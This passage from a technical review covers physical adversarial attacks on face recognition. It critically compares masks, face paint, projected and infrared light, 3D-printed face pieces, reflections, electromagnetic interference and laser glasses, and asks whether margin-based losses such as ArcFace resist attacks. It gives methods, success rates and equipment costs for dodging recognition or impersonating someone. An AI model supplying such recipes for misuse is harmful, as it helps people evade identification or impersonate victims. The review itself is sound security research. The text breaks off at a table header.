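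| Worn by the participant | Frames recognised |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.8% |
| Random coloured pixels | 54.8% |
| Plain blue mask | 53.0% |
| Lower half of a man's face | 30.9% |
| Lower half of a woman's face | 28.4% |
| Computed pattern on fabric | 5.7% |
| Computed pattern on paper | 4.6% |

Covering the mouth and nose with a plain mask lowers the system's performance by about 22 percentage points, and printing the computed pattern on the fabric lowers it by another 47. Random colours have no more effect than a plain mask, so a busy pattern alone is not enough. Printing another person's chin on the mask has about half the added effect of the computed pattern.

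The system raised an alert only if it recognised a person in at least seven of ten consecutive frames. Under that rule, the fabric mask hid 29 of the 30 participants, and no control mask hid more than five. The recorded frames also fooled networks that the team had not used to compute the pattern.

Zolfi and colleagues suggest training networks on such masks. They also tested a simpler defence, in which software paints a plain blue mask over the person's own mask before recognition. This raised the share of recognised frames from 5.7% to 57.3%, about the same as for a real blue mask. It works because software can find the patterned mask and replace it with a standard one, but there is no standard replacement for a patch on the forehead.

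### A pattern on a phone screen

In *From Pixels to Reality* (March 2026), Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues displayed the pattern on a smartphone, held near the attacker's mouth, instead of printing it. They computed the patterns using three public networks, trained with ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace, and tested the patterns on a commercial face recognition camera whose workings they did not know. Five volunteers each tried five patterns per method, five times each, for a total of 125 trials per method.

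The camera failed to identify the user in 56% of trials when the objective included total variation and in 48% when it did not. These results do not support the argument by Leonenkova and colleagues that a screen makes this smoothness penalty unnecessary, although a difference of ten trials among five people could easily be chance. The researchers report that the system still detected the person correctly when the screen was black, white or random, but give no figures for this control.

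They also used the phone to display a pattern made with Zolfi and colleagues' method, and it worked in only 28% of trials. This is not a fair test of the mask, because a phone covers less of the face than the fabric does and the pattern now had to transfer to an unknown network.

### How far the success rates can be compared

The seven trials involved at most 60 different people, half of them in the mask study. Both the objects and the test conditions varied across the trials.

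| Trial | People | Distance and pose | Lighting | Rule for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, Sharif and colleagues, 2016 | 3 | Fixed distance, slight head movement | Indoor, no exterior windows | Most probable of 10 or 143 people, with and without a threshold |
| Glasses, Sharif and colleagues, 2018 | 3 | Fixed distance, head moving in all directions | Indoor, then five brightness levels | Same, with and without a threshold |
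| Hat sticker, Komkov and Petiushko | 10 | Facing the camera; 4 people in eight head positions | Even light; 4 people in three kinds of light | None, similarity reported |
| Face patches, Pautov and colleagues | 2 | Not reported for the test | Not reported | None, similarity reported |
| Fabric mask, Zolfi and colleagues | 30 | Walking down a corridor | Indoor | Similarity below 0.38 |
| Forehead patch, Kaznacheev and colleagues | 10 | Walking towards the camera, head within 15° | Indoor and daylight | Misidentified in a database search |
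| Phone screen, Leonenkova and colleagues | 5 | Phone near the mouth, distance not reported | Not reported | Camera's own decision, threshold unknown |

The success rates for the mask and the forehead patch are not directly comparable, although both come from people walking in front of an ArcFace system. The mask defeated recognition in about 94% of frames and the patch in 63% to 72%, but the mask only had to bring the similarity below 0.38, whereas the patch had to make a stranger's photograph score higher than the wearer's own. A frame in which the wearer's photograph scores 0.30 and the highest-scoring stranger's 0.25 would count as a success for the mask but a failure for the patch. The mask also covers far more of the face. *FACESEC*, by Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), tested different attacks on the same five systems and found that face masks were usually the most effective. It also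 found that systems that allow for unknown people were more vulnerable than those that choose from a fixed list, which is another reason not to compare the glasses trials directly with the mask trial.

The per-frame success rate an attack needs also depends on its goal. Impersonating a bank customer may take only one good frame, while getting past a watchlist camera requires defeating almost all of them. ArcFace still recognized people wearing the forehead patch in about a third of frames, so a camera that acts on a single match would probably have caught most of them within seconds.

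Comparisons within one trial are more reliable than comparisons between trials, because the camera, the people and the rule stay the same. The comparisons with plain masks and the grey rectangle establish that computed patterns do far more than cover part of the face. A rate from one trial may not hold in another, as the glasses attack showed when the same team repeated it with the same wearers and got a very different rate.

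Few of the published tests use a complete system outside the laboratory. Of 40 papers published between 2016 and 2024, Wang and colleagues list 26 with laboratory tests and four with tests in uncontrolled conditions. As of July 2026, Wei, Yu and Zhao (*Face De-Identification*, 2026) still found no standard benchmark that covers video from several angles, different sensors and liveness checks under varied lighting. They also found no studies of how well the attacks work when an operator changes the threshold.

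## Makeup, projected light, 3D shapes and sensor interference

A camera records the light that a face reflects. For each pixel and colour channel, the recorded value is roughly

c = ∫ L(λ) · ρ(λ) · σ(λ) dλ,

where L(λ) is the light falling on the skin at wavelength λ, ρ(λ) is the share that the skin reflects and σ(λ) is the sensor's sensitivity. Printed accessories replace part of the skin with paper or fabric. An attacker can also paint the skin, shine light on it, reshape the face with a printed piece, put a second image in front of the lens or disturb the sensor.

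### Paint and makeup

Makeup changes ρ(λ). It follows the curves of the face and moves with the skin, so it avoids the bending problem of flat stickers, but nobody can paint a pattern by hand with pixel accuracy. Most work on adversarial makeup has aimed at impersonation. The early method Adv-Makeup computes eye shadow, and ImU computes a makeup style that includes lipstick. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) points out that ImU needs photographs of both the user and the person being impersonated, and a new computation for every user.

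Their own method looks for a single dodging pattern that works on all faces. It uses only stripes and chevrons, and the software adjusts their width, angle and colours. No stripe may be narrower than a sixteenth of the image, because a person has to paint it. At each step, the software blends the pattern over LFW faces at 40% opacity and changes it to lower the cosine similarity between photographs of the same person.

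Borsukiewicz and colleagues first used an image generator to add the patterns to 92 photographs of 32 people. They then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs in even light, in five poses and at two distances. The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the networks recognised, for five of the ten networks and on average.

| Network | Generated images, best chevrons | Live, no paint | Live, random pattern | Live, best chevrons |
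|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | 3.5% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 55.3% |
| IResNet18 | 16.8% | 100% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| IResNet50 | 31.0% | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| IResNet100 | 11.7% | 100% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| TransFace | 49.7% | 100% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| Average of all ten | 26.2% | 99.5% | 94.9% | 80.2% |

The attack was much weaker in reality than in simulation. IResNet100 recognised 95% of the real pairs but only 12% of the generated ones. Random paint alone accounts for about 5 of the 19 percentage points lost on average. Size does not explain the differences between the three IResNets, because the smallest did best and the middle one worst, although the team suggests that larger ones resist better.

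The test conditions favoured the networks. The team photographed each person on a single day and tuned the thresholds to the unpainted photographs, so genuine pairs started well above the threshold. Paint might cause more failed matches against a ten-year-old passport photograph. Several volunteers reported that Face ID no longer unlocked their phones, which the team attributes to a strict threshold. These reports are anecdotal, and Face ID uses near-infrared light, in which the paint may look quite different.

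### Light on the face

A projector changes L(λ). It can only add light, so its effect depends on how bright the surroundings are. Suppose skin reflects 40% of the light, the room supplies 100 units and the projector adds 50. The reflected light then rises from 40 to 60 units, or 50%. If the room light is ten times as strong, the same projector raises the reflected light from 400 to 420 units, or 5%, and the pattern almost disappears.

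A projector lets an attacker switch victims without making anything. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) used an ordinary camera and projector, calibrated them once for the surroundings and then attacked different enrolled users. Projection loses colour and fine detail, but *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allowed for both losses when computing the pattern. Similarity scores fell by an average of only 14% between the digital attack and the physical one.

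*ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) simulates the whole path from projector to image file. According to the *Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025), the simulation combines the projector's spectrum with that of sunlight, multiplies the sum by a reflectance curve for skin and converts the result to colours. A small neural network then imitates the camera's processing, such as colour correction and noise removal. The reflectance curve is for Asian skin, so the prediction may be less accurate for other people. The team also shifts and rotates the pattern at random during the computation, and reports that misalignment was negligible in 50 physical tests.

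Infrared light can form a pattern that cameras detect but people cannot see. Camera sensors usually respond to wavelengths from 400 to 1,000 nanometres, while people see only up to about 700. *Invisible Mask* (2018) used small infrared lamps on a cap, and reports a success rate above 70% in finding a workable pattern in simulation across a large set of photographs. Wang, Liu and colleagues object in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (2024) that the physical test had only one attacker and four successful targets, and that nobody checked the large simulation against real attacks. They also warn about placing strong lamps so close to the wearer's eyes.

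Some of these devices become less effective as face detectors improve. Privacy Visor, an earlier pair of glasses with infrared lamps, was meant to stop cameras from finding a face at all. When Wang and colleagues ran its published pictures through two modern detectors, both found the faces.

### Cameras that work in near-infrared

Some phones and door systems supply their own near-infrared light and record how the face reflects it. Their images change little with room lighting or makeup. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif tested whether printed glasses could still fool such systems. A near-infrared image has only one channel, so the attacker needs shades of grey instead of colours. The printer could only produce shades from about 40 to 180 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the attack penalises shades outside that range.

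Three people wore the glasses in a dark room and posed for ten photographs per attack. Each of six networks compared the infrared photographs with visible-light pictures of up to 361 people. When the attackers had full access to the networks, 98% of dodging attempts and 78% of impersonation attempts succeeded. Most of the 18 impersonation combinations of wearer, target and network gave all-or-nothing results, with 12 working in all ten photographs and two in none.

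Adversarial training with rectangular patches lowered the impersonation rate on one network to 37% but left dodging at 97%. The glasses were less effective against networks they were not computed for. Those computed for one version of LightCNN dodged the other versions in 23% to 63% of photographs, but they dodged ResNeSt, a different design, in at most 13% and never impersonated anyone on it. The trial, with three wearers in one room, therefore shows a serious weakness to white-box attacks and a much smaller one to black-box attacks.

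An attacker can also target infrared face recognition without printing a visible pattern. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) uses an infrared-absorbing ink that people can't see but the camera records as dark patches on the skin. The attack software adjusts only the patches' shapes and positions, and it models how skin reflects infrared so that the simulated patches match the real ones. Without access to the target networks, the attack succeeded in 82.46% of physical tests on average, compared with 64.18% for earlier methods.

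### Printing part of another face

A depth camera can detect that a flat pattern has no relief. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents AT3D, which computes a shape as well as a pattern. The attacker 3D-prints the piece in colour and attaches it to the face, covering the eyes, the eyes and nose, or roughly the area of a respirator.

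Yang and colleagues found that such a piece transfers poorly to other networks if it is computed in the obvious way, by adjusting the position and colour of every point in a mesh, a surface made of thousands of linked points. With so much freedom, the search finds details that fool the surrogate but have no effect on another network. It also produces surfaces that intersect themselves and points that end up far from the rest.

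They therefore search the parameters of a 3D morphable model, a statistical model of how human faces vary. It describes a face's shape S and colouring T as an average plus weighted directions of variation:

S = S̄ + B_id α + B_exp β,  T = T̄ + B_tex τ.

Here S̄ and T̄ are the averages, and the matrices B hold the directions for identity, expression and colouring. The weights α, β and τ contain 80, 64 and 80 numbers, so the search covers 224 values. Graphics software draws the resulting piece on the attacker's photograph, and the gradient of the similarity score is backpropagated through this drawing step to the weights.

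Every candidate is now a plausible piece of a face, so the search can't raise the score with a speck of colour in one corner and has to change broad features such as the shape of the nose. Other networks are more likely to use those features too, which is consistent with the better transfer that the team measured.

The search begins with the victim's shape and colouring, set in the attacker's pose, because other starting points gave inconsistent results on unknown networks. Some of the attack's success may therefore come simply from wearing something that looks like part of the victim's face.

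Yang and colleagues tested AT3D on three commercial recognition services, four commercial liveness services, two phones and two door systems. They report that it misled several of them, including phones that recognized the wearer as the victim and unlocked. In their comparison of methods, they count 50 physical tests for AT3D and ten for Face3DAdv, an earlier method that also fits its patches to the three-dimensional face. Face3DAdv's tests included commercial liveness checks but no commercial recognition service, so they could not show whether an attacker would pass both.

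### A reflection between face and camera

A slanted pane of glass shows what is behind it and also reflects what is beside it. Nineteenth-century theatres used this illusion, called Pepper's ghost, to put a transparent figure on stage. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, use it to lay a victim's face over the attacker's before the light reaches the lens. If the glass reflects a share R of the light, the camera records

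I = (1 − R) · I_attacker + R · I_ghost.

By the laws of reflection, a single surface of ordinary glass at 45 degrees reflects about 5% of the light. A pane has two surfaces, which together reflect about 9%, the value Fitzsimmons and Czajka estimate for their setup. The ghost must therefore be much brighter than the attacker. At equal brightness it supplies 9% of the picture, and at ten times the brightness, the maximum tested, it supplies about half.

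The researchers displayed photographs of 100 people on a laptop, reflected another face from a tablet and filmed the mixture with a phone, so no live person took part. The next table gives results for 8,482 video frames at a false accept rate of 1%. AdaFace is a loss that adapts its margin to image quality, and buffalo_l is a public network trained with the ArcFace loss.

| Network | Frames matched to the ghost | Frames matched to a third person | Unattacked genuine images rejected |
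|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.00% | 13.46% | 0.00% |
| buffalo_l | 7.26% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AdaFace | 5.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| VGG-Face | 2.84% | 0.38% | 3.70% |
| MagFace | 0.00% | 0.04% | 14.81% |

The paper's headline rate of 32.75%, for ArcFace at a false accept rate of 5%, includes matches to anyone other than the attacker. Only 6.73% of frames matched the intended victim, and none did at a false accept rate of 1%. Matches to a third person are weak evidence of an attack, because a system that compares a frame with 98 uninvolved people at a false accept rate of 1% should produce about one false match by chance. MagFace looks the most resistant, but it also rejected one in seven genuine images when there was no attack.

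The liveness result is even weaker. With the ghost at full strength, three detectors passed between 79.5% and 94.5% of the images as live. But they also passed 90% to 95% of the images without a ghost, which were photographs of a laptop screen and should have failed. Adding the ghost lowered the pass rate for two of the three. These detectors were poor, so the test can't establish that a reflection would get a real person past a good one.

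### Interference inside the camera

A camera sensor turns light into electrical signals and reads them out in a precisely timed sequence. A changing magnetic field induces currents in nearby circuits and can disturb that timing. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) placed a wire loop around an unopened Samsung phone, and coloured vertical stripes appeared across its front camera's pictures. The attacker can't shape the stripes to resemble a chosen victim, so the attack is mainly useful for dodging recognition.

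The researchers filmed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen, with and without interference, and tested seven recognition systems. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, DINOv3 rejected every genuine pair under attack, and the commercial system VeriLook rejected 22%, failing completely for 11 of the 50 people. Two large networks trained with the ArcFace loss rejected none. GhostFaceNet, a much smaller network trained with the same loss, rejected 6.0% without interference and 8.4% with it. This increase is much smaller than the spread of about 20 percentage points in the results under attack.

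Fitzsimmons and Czajka's test doesn't support their conclusion that the best defence is a model trained with ArcFace, because they compared frames within the same clip. In attacked clips, both frames carried the stripes, whereas a real system compares a new picture with a clean stored one. Two striped frames could match each other well even if neither matched the stored photograph. DINOv3 is a general-purpose image network, so its failure is little evidence about face recognition products. The strictest threshold came from 1,225 pairs of strangers, so about one pair determined it.

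Light can also disturb the camera directly. Wang and colleagues built a tiny infrared laser into a pair of glasses and pointed it at the camera lens. As the beam passes through the lens elements, it forms rings on the sensor that saturate some pixels and add red to others. A weak beam may cause the network to identify the wearer as someone else, a stronger one hides the wearer's identity, and the strongest prevents the face from being detected at all.

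In this study, each of 15 live attackers could pass as at least one person in a database of 1,000 when tested against the DeepFace network. Impersonating a chosen person was far harder. Across 190 laser settings and five randomly chosen targets, at most 0.77% of attempts on any target succeeded, and nobody ever matched two of the five. Attackers evaded FaceNet at an average of 18 of the 190 settings, too few for someone who must not be recognised while searching for a setting that works.

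The team first simulates the rings on photographs to choose promising settings and pairs of attacker and target before approaching the camera. They give 80% success within eight seconds as an example result. Because this rate applies to selected pairs, it is weak evidence of the risk to a particular person. The matching rule also has a large effect. In simulation, the same DeepFace network matched the attackers to 722 of the 1,000 people with one distance measure and to 181 with another.

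### Cost, visibility and liveness checks

| Attack | Equipment | What a bystander could notice | Liveness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face paint, Borsukiewicz and colleagues | Water-based paint, 5 to 10 minutes to apply | Bold stripes or chevrons | Not tested |
| Projected light, Liu and colleagues | Portable projector | The pattern and the projector | Argued to pass because nothing covers the face |
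| Infrared glasses, Cohen and Sharif | Printed paper on 3D-printed frames | Patterned grey glasses | Not tested |
| AT3D, Yang and colleagues | Colour 3D printing | A piece covering part of the face | Passed commercial checks |
| Reflection, Fitzsimmons and Czajka | Bright screen and a pane of glass | Glass in front of the camera | Passed detectors that also passed plain screen images |
| Electromagnetic interference, Fitzsimmons and Czajka | $3,418 as tested, about $400 with cheaper parts | A wire loop around the phone | Not tested |
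| Laser glasses, Wang and colleagues | Laser diode at $70 to $90 | Glasses with a small diode, no visible beam | Not part of the recognition process described |

The teams disagree about cost and visibility, and each one's comparison favours its own method. Wang and colleagues rate projection as expensive and conspicuous, while Liu and colleagues present their projector as quicker and cheaper than 3D printing. To test appearance, Liu and colleagues taught 30 people about such attacks and then had them choose among pictures of three methods, but a picture of the face doesn't show the projector in front of it.

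They also disagree about liveness checks. Liu and colleagues say that skin-like masks often fail because they cover the face, whereas Yang and colleagues report that AT3D passed commercial checks. Both can be true of different products. A printed nose, as in AT3D, has depth and reflects infrared much as skin does, so it looks normal to the extra cameras that expose a flat photograph. Projected visible light would barely show in an infrared image, which may help it pass a liveness check but would make the attack useless against a system that recognises faces in infrared.

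Cohen and Sharif note that an operator could post staff to check for facial accessories, which is expensive but needs no new technology. A guard would probably also notice a projector, a pane of glass or a painted face, but would miss infrared-absorbing ink because the skin would look bare.

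## Do angular margins make attacks harder?

A margin-based loss pulls the embeddings of one person's photographs together and pushes those of different people apart. An attacker has to move an embedding across the gap to change the system's decision, so a wider gap should require a larger change to the image. The CosFace paper calls its loss more robust for this reason. Yet a paper sticker on a hat defeated a 100-layer ArcFace network, and changes of about two intensity levels defeated the public ArcFace network. These attacks show that ArcFace networks are easy to fool, but networks trained without a margin might be even easier to fool. Testing whether the margin helps requires comparing networks that differ only in their loss.

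### What a wider gap could protect

Write θ(x, r) for the angle between the embeddings of images x and r, and T for the angle at the threshold, so that the system declares a match when θ(x, r) is at most T. Suppose that a change δ to an image never turns its embedding by more than L · ‖δ‖ degrees. (L here is a rate, not the training loss.) The angle between two directions is never larger than the sum of their angles to a third direction, so

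θ(x + δ, r) ≤ θ(x, r) + L · ‖δ‖.

Dodging succeeds only if the left side exceeds T, which cannot happen while L · ‖δ‖ is smaller than T − θ(x, r). The same reasoning covers impersonation, where the attacker has to bring the angle to the victim's photograph down to T. If g is the distance in degrees between a pair's angle and the threshold, no change smaller than

g / L

can alter the decision.

In an invented example, the threshold is 74° and two photographs of one person are 50° apart, so the gap g is 24°. If a typical change of one intensity level can turn an embedding by at most 30°, then L is 30° per level and the attacker needs a change of at least 0.8 levels. A better loss that widened the gap to 30° would raise this minimum to 1.0. But if the new loss also raised L to 40° per level, the minimum would be 0.75, a weaker guarantee than the original 0.8 despite the wider gap.

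Angular margins act on g, but directly only for people in the training set. The gain is smaller for new people. On LFW, Deng and colleagues measured the average angle between neighbouring people's centres and the average angle from a photograph to its own centre. The first exceeded the second by 31.6° with normalised softmax and by 38.5° with ArcFace, a 22% larger difference. As a crude estimate, attackers would need changes roughly a fifth larger if L stayed the same.

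A larger margin doesn't reliably widen the gap for people not seen in training, either. *SFace* (2022) compares losses on the same ResNet50 network, trained on CASIA-WebFace and tested on IJB-C with no attacker involved. At a false accept rate of 1 in 100,000, the network trained with softmax accepted 64.57% of genuine pairs. With ArcFace, it accepted 73.55% at a margin of 0.3, 72.49% at 0.4 and 70.15% at 0.5, so the smallest of the three margins separated people best. With SphereFace, it accepted 46.73%, well below softmax.

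The loss puts no upper bound on L, because it is computed without altered images, but it does imply a lower bound. If two training photographs differ by d and their embeddings are separated by an angle θ, the embedding must turn by at least θ as one photograph is changed into the other, so L is at least θ/d. Training that pushes the two embeddings further apart raises this bound, since d stays the same. Training that pulls together the embeddings of one person's photographs lowers the bound for those pairs.

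Neither effect probably matters much, because L seems to be far above the floor. Suppose that photographs of two strangers differ by a typical 50 levels and their embeddings by 90°. The floor is then 1.8° per level. In the tests described below, an attack on an ArcFace network with a threshold of 74° made two strangers match with a typical change of only 0.62 levels. If the strangers started near 90°, the embedding turned at about 26° per level. L therefore depends mainly on how the network treats images that lie between the training photographs, which the loss has no term for.

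Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, explain why few people calculate it. Finding the exact value is NP-hard even for a network with two layers, which in practice rules it out for large networks. Approximating it often takes minutes for a single image. They ran one such approximation, CLEVER, on nine face recognition systems, and it took between 1.2 and 7.8 hours per system on average. CLEVER also works only for changes measured by a norm, so it can't cover a change of pose or a pair of glasses.

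Most researchers therefore attack the network and record the smallest change that works. The true minimum lies between g/L and that recorded change, which a better attack could still lower.

### Five losses on one network

RobFR, a 2020 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, includes such a comparison. Five of its 15 networks share one backbone (the part that computes the embedding), a 50-layer design called IResNet50 with 43.6 million parameters. One of the five was trained with softmax and the other four with margin-based losses. The team set each network's threshold to give the best accuracy on LFW, then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for 100 steps on LFW pairs. The last two columns give the median of the smallest typical change that worked, in intensity levels out of 255.

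| Loss | Clean accuracy | Threshold as an angle | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.6% | 70° | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| SphereFace | 99.6% | 69° | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| AM-Softmax | 99.2% | 63° | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| CosFace | 99.7% | 77° | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| ArcFace | 99.7% | 74° | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Impersonation was easier against all four margin-based networks than against the softmax network. The change needed was 11% smaller for SphereFace, 13% for ArcFace, 23% for CosFace and 31% for AM-Softmax. Dodging required a larger change for CosFace (9%) and ArcFace (4%) than for softmax, but a smaller one for SphereFace and AM-Softmax.

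The same pattern appeared with the benchmark's FGSM, BIM and momentum BIM attacks, each run under two norms. Softmax resisted impersonation best in all six tests, and CosFace resisted dodging best. ArcFace resisted dodging slightly better than softmax in five of the six. Yang and colleagues report that their overall conclusions also held on three other sets of faces, including one of video frames and one that pairs frontal views with profiles.

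These differences would not protect anyone, because even the highest figure in the table is less than one intensity level. Under the ℓ∞ norm, BIM could dodge recognition by the CosFace network with a maximum change of 1.78 levels, less than a quarter of the common budget of 8.

### Does the threshold explain the differences?

A loose threshold makes dodging harder and impersonation easier, so the results could reflect where each threshold lies rather than how each network responds to an attack. CosFace, which has the loosest threshold (77°, against 70° for softmax), fits this explanation because dodging was harder and impersonation was easier. ArcFace, at 74°, also fits.

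Differences in threshold do not explain the AM-Softmax results. Its threshold of 63° is the strictest of the five, which should make impersonation harder, yet impersonation took a smaller change on this network than on any other. Thresholds also explain the SphereFace results poorly, because its threshold is within about a degree of softmax's and both attacks were still easier on SphereFace.

Adding the two medians in each row of the table removes most of the threshold's influence. If two photographs of one person lie at an angle θ₁, photographs of two strangers lie at θ₂, and the threshold is T, then the gap is T − θ₁ for dodging and θ₂ − T for impersonation. These add up to θ₂ − θ₁, which doesn't depend on T. The sum of the medians therefore roughly measures the pixel changes needed to cross the whole distance between matching and non-matching pairs. It is 1.49 for softmax, 1.43 for ArcFace,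 1.40 for CosFace, 1.33 for SphereFace and 1.23 for AM-Softmax.

By this measure softmax ranks first and ArcFace second, as they do for each of the other six attacks. The small difference between them deserves little weight, because medians don't add up exactly and an embedding may turn faster in one direction than in the other. But the LFW angles suggested a gain of about 22% for ArcFace, and its sum is 4% lower than softmax's. Part of the mismatch may come from the baseline, since the LFW angles compared ArcFace with normalised softmax. Otherwise, the simplest reading is that margins changed g and L together, and the wider gap did not make attacks harder.

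Checking this reading would require the typical angles of matching and non-matching pairs for each network, but Yang and colleagues report only the thresholds, not those angles. AM-Softmax could be easy to attack because the angles between its embeddings of different people are unusually close to the threshold, because an attack turns those embeddings unusually fast, or both.

### One formula, two results

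AM-Softmax and CosFace are two names for the same loss, but the network labelled CosFace required a 15% larger change for dodging and a 12% larger one for impersonation than the network labelled AM-Softmax. Its threshold was also 14° looser, and its clean accuracy was half a percentage point higher.

Something other than the formula must have caused this. The two networks may have had different margins, scales, training data, training schedules or random starting values. The benchmark doesn't report the margin, scale or training set for these five networks, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

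The twin networks differ by 0.11 levels on dodging, nearly four times the 0.03 that separates ArcFace from softmax, so ArcFace's small advantage there is not evidence that its margin makes dodging harder. The impersonation result is somewhat firmer, because the twins differ by 0.06 and the four margin-based networks fall short of softmax by 0.08 to 0.22. Still, one pair of networks is very little evidence of how much results vary from one training run to the next.

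### How much the architecture matters

RobFR also allows the opposite comparison, with the loss fixed and the backbone changing. Eight of its networks use the CosFace loss:

| Backbone | Parameters (millions) | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IResNet50 | 43.6 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| ResNet50 | 40.3 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Sphere20 | 22.7 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| MobileNet | 3.8 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.9 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
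| ShuffleNetV2 | 1.8 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| MobileFaceNet | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more than the loss and recommend larger backbones. Their figures support this for dodging, where the best backbone required a change 44% larger than the worst, while the best of the five losses required one 21% larger than the worst. For impersonation, the loss mattered at least as much, with a difference of 45% between the best and worst losses and 41% between the best and worst backbones.

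IResNet50 and ShuffleNetV2 are easy to compare because they have the same loss and exactly the same threshold. IResNet50, the larger network, required changes 39% larger for dodging and 28% larger for impersonation. But size doesn't explain all the differences in the table. MobileFaceNet, which was designed for faces, is the smallest of the eight networks, yet it withstood both attacks better than the other four small ones. It also withstood dodging better than Sphere20, which has 19 times as many parameters, although Sphere20 is a public network that may have been trained differently.

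*FaceSec*, the framework by Tong and colleagues, approaches architecture from the attacker's side. It measures how much an attacker gains from knowing the target's architecture, its training photographs, or both. The targets were five networks, each retrained to recognise the same 100 people, and the attacker built a surrogate from whatever they knew. If they didn't know the architecture, they combined four networks of other designs. The team simulated the glasses, stickers and masks digitally. Averaged over the five targets, dodging succeeded at these rates:

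| Attack | Attacker knows neither | Photographs only | Architecture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise, 8/255 | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Glasses | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Face mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Knowing the photographs added almost nothing for glasses and stickers, while knowing the architecture raised success by about 40 percentage points.

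The experiment probably exaggerates this difference. An attacker without the original photographs used other pictures of the same 100 people, a close substitute that few real attackers would have. Tong and colleagues also started each network from a public pretrained model with the same architecture. If they built the surrogates in the same way, an attacker who knew the architecture also had the target's starting parameters, which is much more information than the architecture alone.

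Their test on open-set systems avoids both problems. They attacked FaceNet through a second FaceNet trained on different people, and 94% of the faint-noise attacks transferred. When they used a combination of four other architectures instead, 55% transferred. So architecture seems to matter a good deal for transfer, at least with this kind of attack. For stickers, which hardly ever transferred, and masks, which usually did, architecture mattered about as much as training data.

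Three of the five targets had ArcFace backbones of 18, 50 and 101 layers, pretrained with the same loss on the same data. When one faint pattern had to work on ten people at once, it succeeded for 64% of faces on the smallest network, 37% on the middle one and 24% on the largest. For glasses, the rates were 44%, 38% and 19%. Depth helped here only because the attacker had to use one pattern for everyone. When each face got its own pattern and the attacker knew the whole network, at least 94% of dodging attempts succeeded on all three networks. Depth did not help in the face paint trial either, where the smallest of three such networks recognised the most people.

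### Attacks that carry over between margin-trained networks

A popular loss can also help attackers. In transfer tests by Yang and colleagues, the AM-Softmax, CosFace and ArcFace networks were vulnerable to attacks built against one another, which the team attributes to the additive margin they all use. Their similar backbones also help attacks transfer, but the softmax and SphereFace networks share that backbone and the team does not include them in this group, so the loss probably contributes too.

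Perturbations computed on FaceNet transferred worst. FaceNet uses the triplet loss and a different architecture, and the benchmark can't separate their effects. Yang and colleagues suggest that an unusual combination of backbone and loss would restrict transfer from common public networks. That would be a fairly weak defence, because it works only while attackers lack a similar surrogate. Still, an operator who chooses the most common loss makes it easier for attackers to choose a surrogate.

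### Tests in which ArcFace looks stronger

Several studies rank ArcFace networks as more robust than others, and they seem to contradict RobFR. Tong and colleagues state that the ArcFace architecture tends to be more robust. When the attacker knew everything about the target network, impersonation with stickers succeeded every time on VGGFace and FaceNet, but 94%, 58% and 50% of the time on the three ArcFace networks. RobFR, by contrast, found margins at a disadvantage against impersonation.

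These results are not evidence about the loss, however, because the ArcFace networks also had different backbones and original training data from VGGFace and FaceNet. For this test, the team had also given every network a new final layer and retrained it with ordinary softmax, so the ArcFace loss had affected only the weights that retraining started from.

In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022), Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues edited the pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses of generated faces. The team judged the edits small enough to leave the person recognisable. Each network then had to pick the right person out of 100,000. ArcFace did so for 84.9% of the edited faces, and two versions of FaceNet for 76.9% and 71.0%.

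The two FaceNets differ only in their training data, which accounts for the 5.9-percentage-point gap between them. ArcFace's 8.0-point lead over the better FaceNet comes from differences in loss, backbone and data combined. The order reversed when the team allowed edits eight times as large. ArcFace then recognised 4.1% of faces and the FaceNets 12.6% and 7.3%, although edits that large may well turn the face into somebody else's.

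In the electromagnetic interference study, Fitzsimmons and Czajka suggested that their ArcFace networks did well because the loss makes a network especially good at telling subtly different people apart. This could raise or lower g/L, since a network that responds strongly to subtle differences between faces may respond just as strongly to subtle tampering. GhostFaceNet did worse with the same loss, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka attributed to the smaller capacity of its architecture.

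Even a sound ranking for one attack may not hold for another. Zhang and Sun tested nine systems against eight kinds of change, including glasses, masks, lighting, age and pose. One system, which combines an attention-based network with AdaCos, a related loss that has no margin, was among the most robust to changes of pose but among the least robust to glasses, where it scored zero. Each system pairs its loss with a different backbone, so this test can't isolate the effect of the loss either, and Zhang and Sun suspect that the architecture causes such reversals.

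### A comparison from 2026

The BoundStyle study by Shapira and colleagues allows a more recent comparison on a single backbone, because three of its seven networks use MobileFaceNet: a baseline, one trained with MagFace and one with ArcFace. The table gives the share of same-person pairs that each network still matched after an attack with full access, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The sizes limit how far each attack can change the image generator's code, and they are not comparable between the two attacks.

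| Attack and photographs | Baseline | MagFace | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|---|
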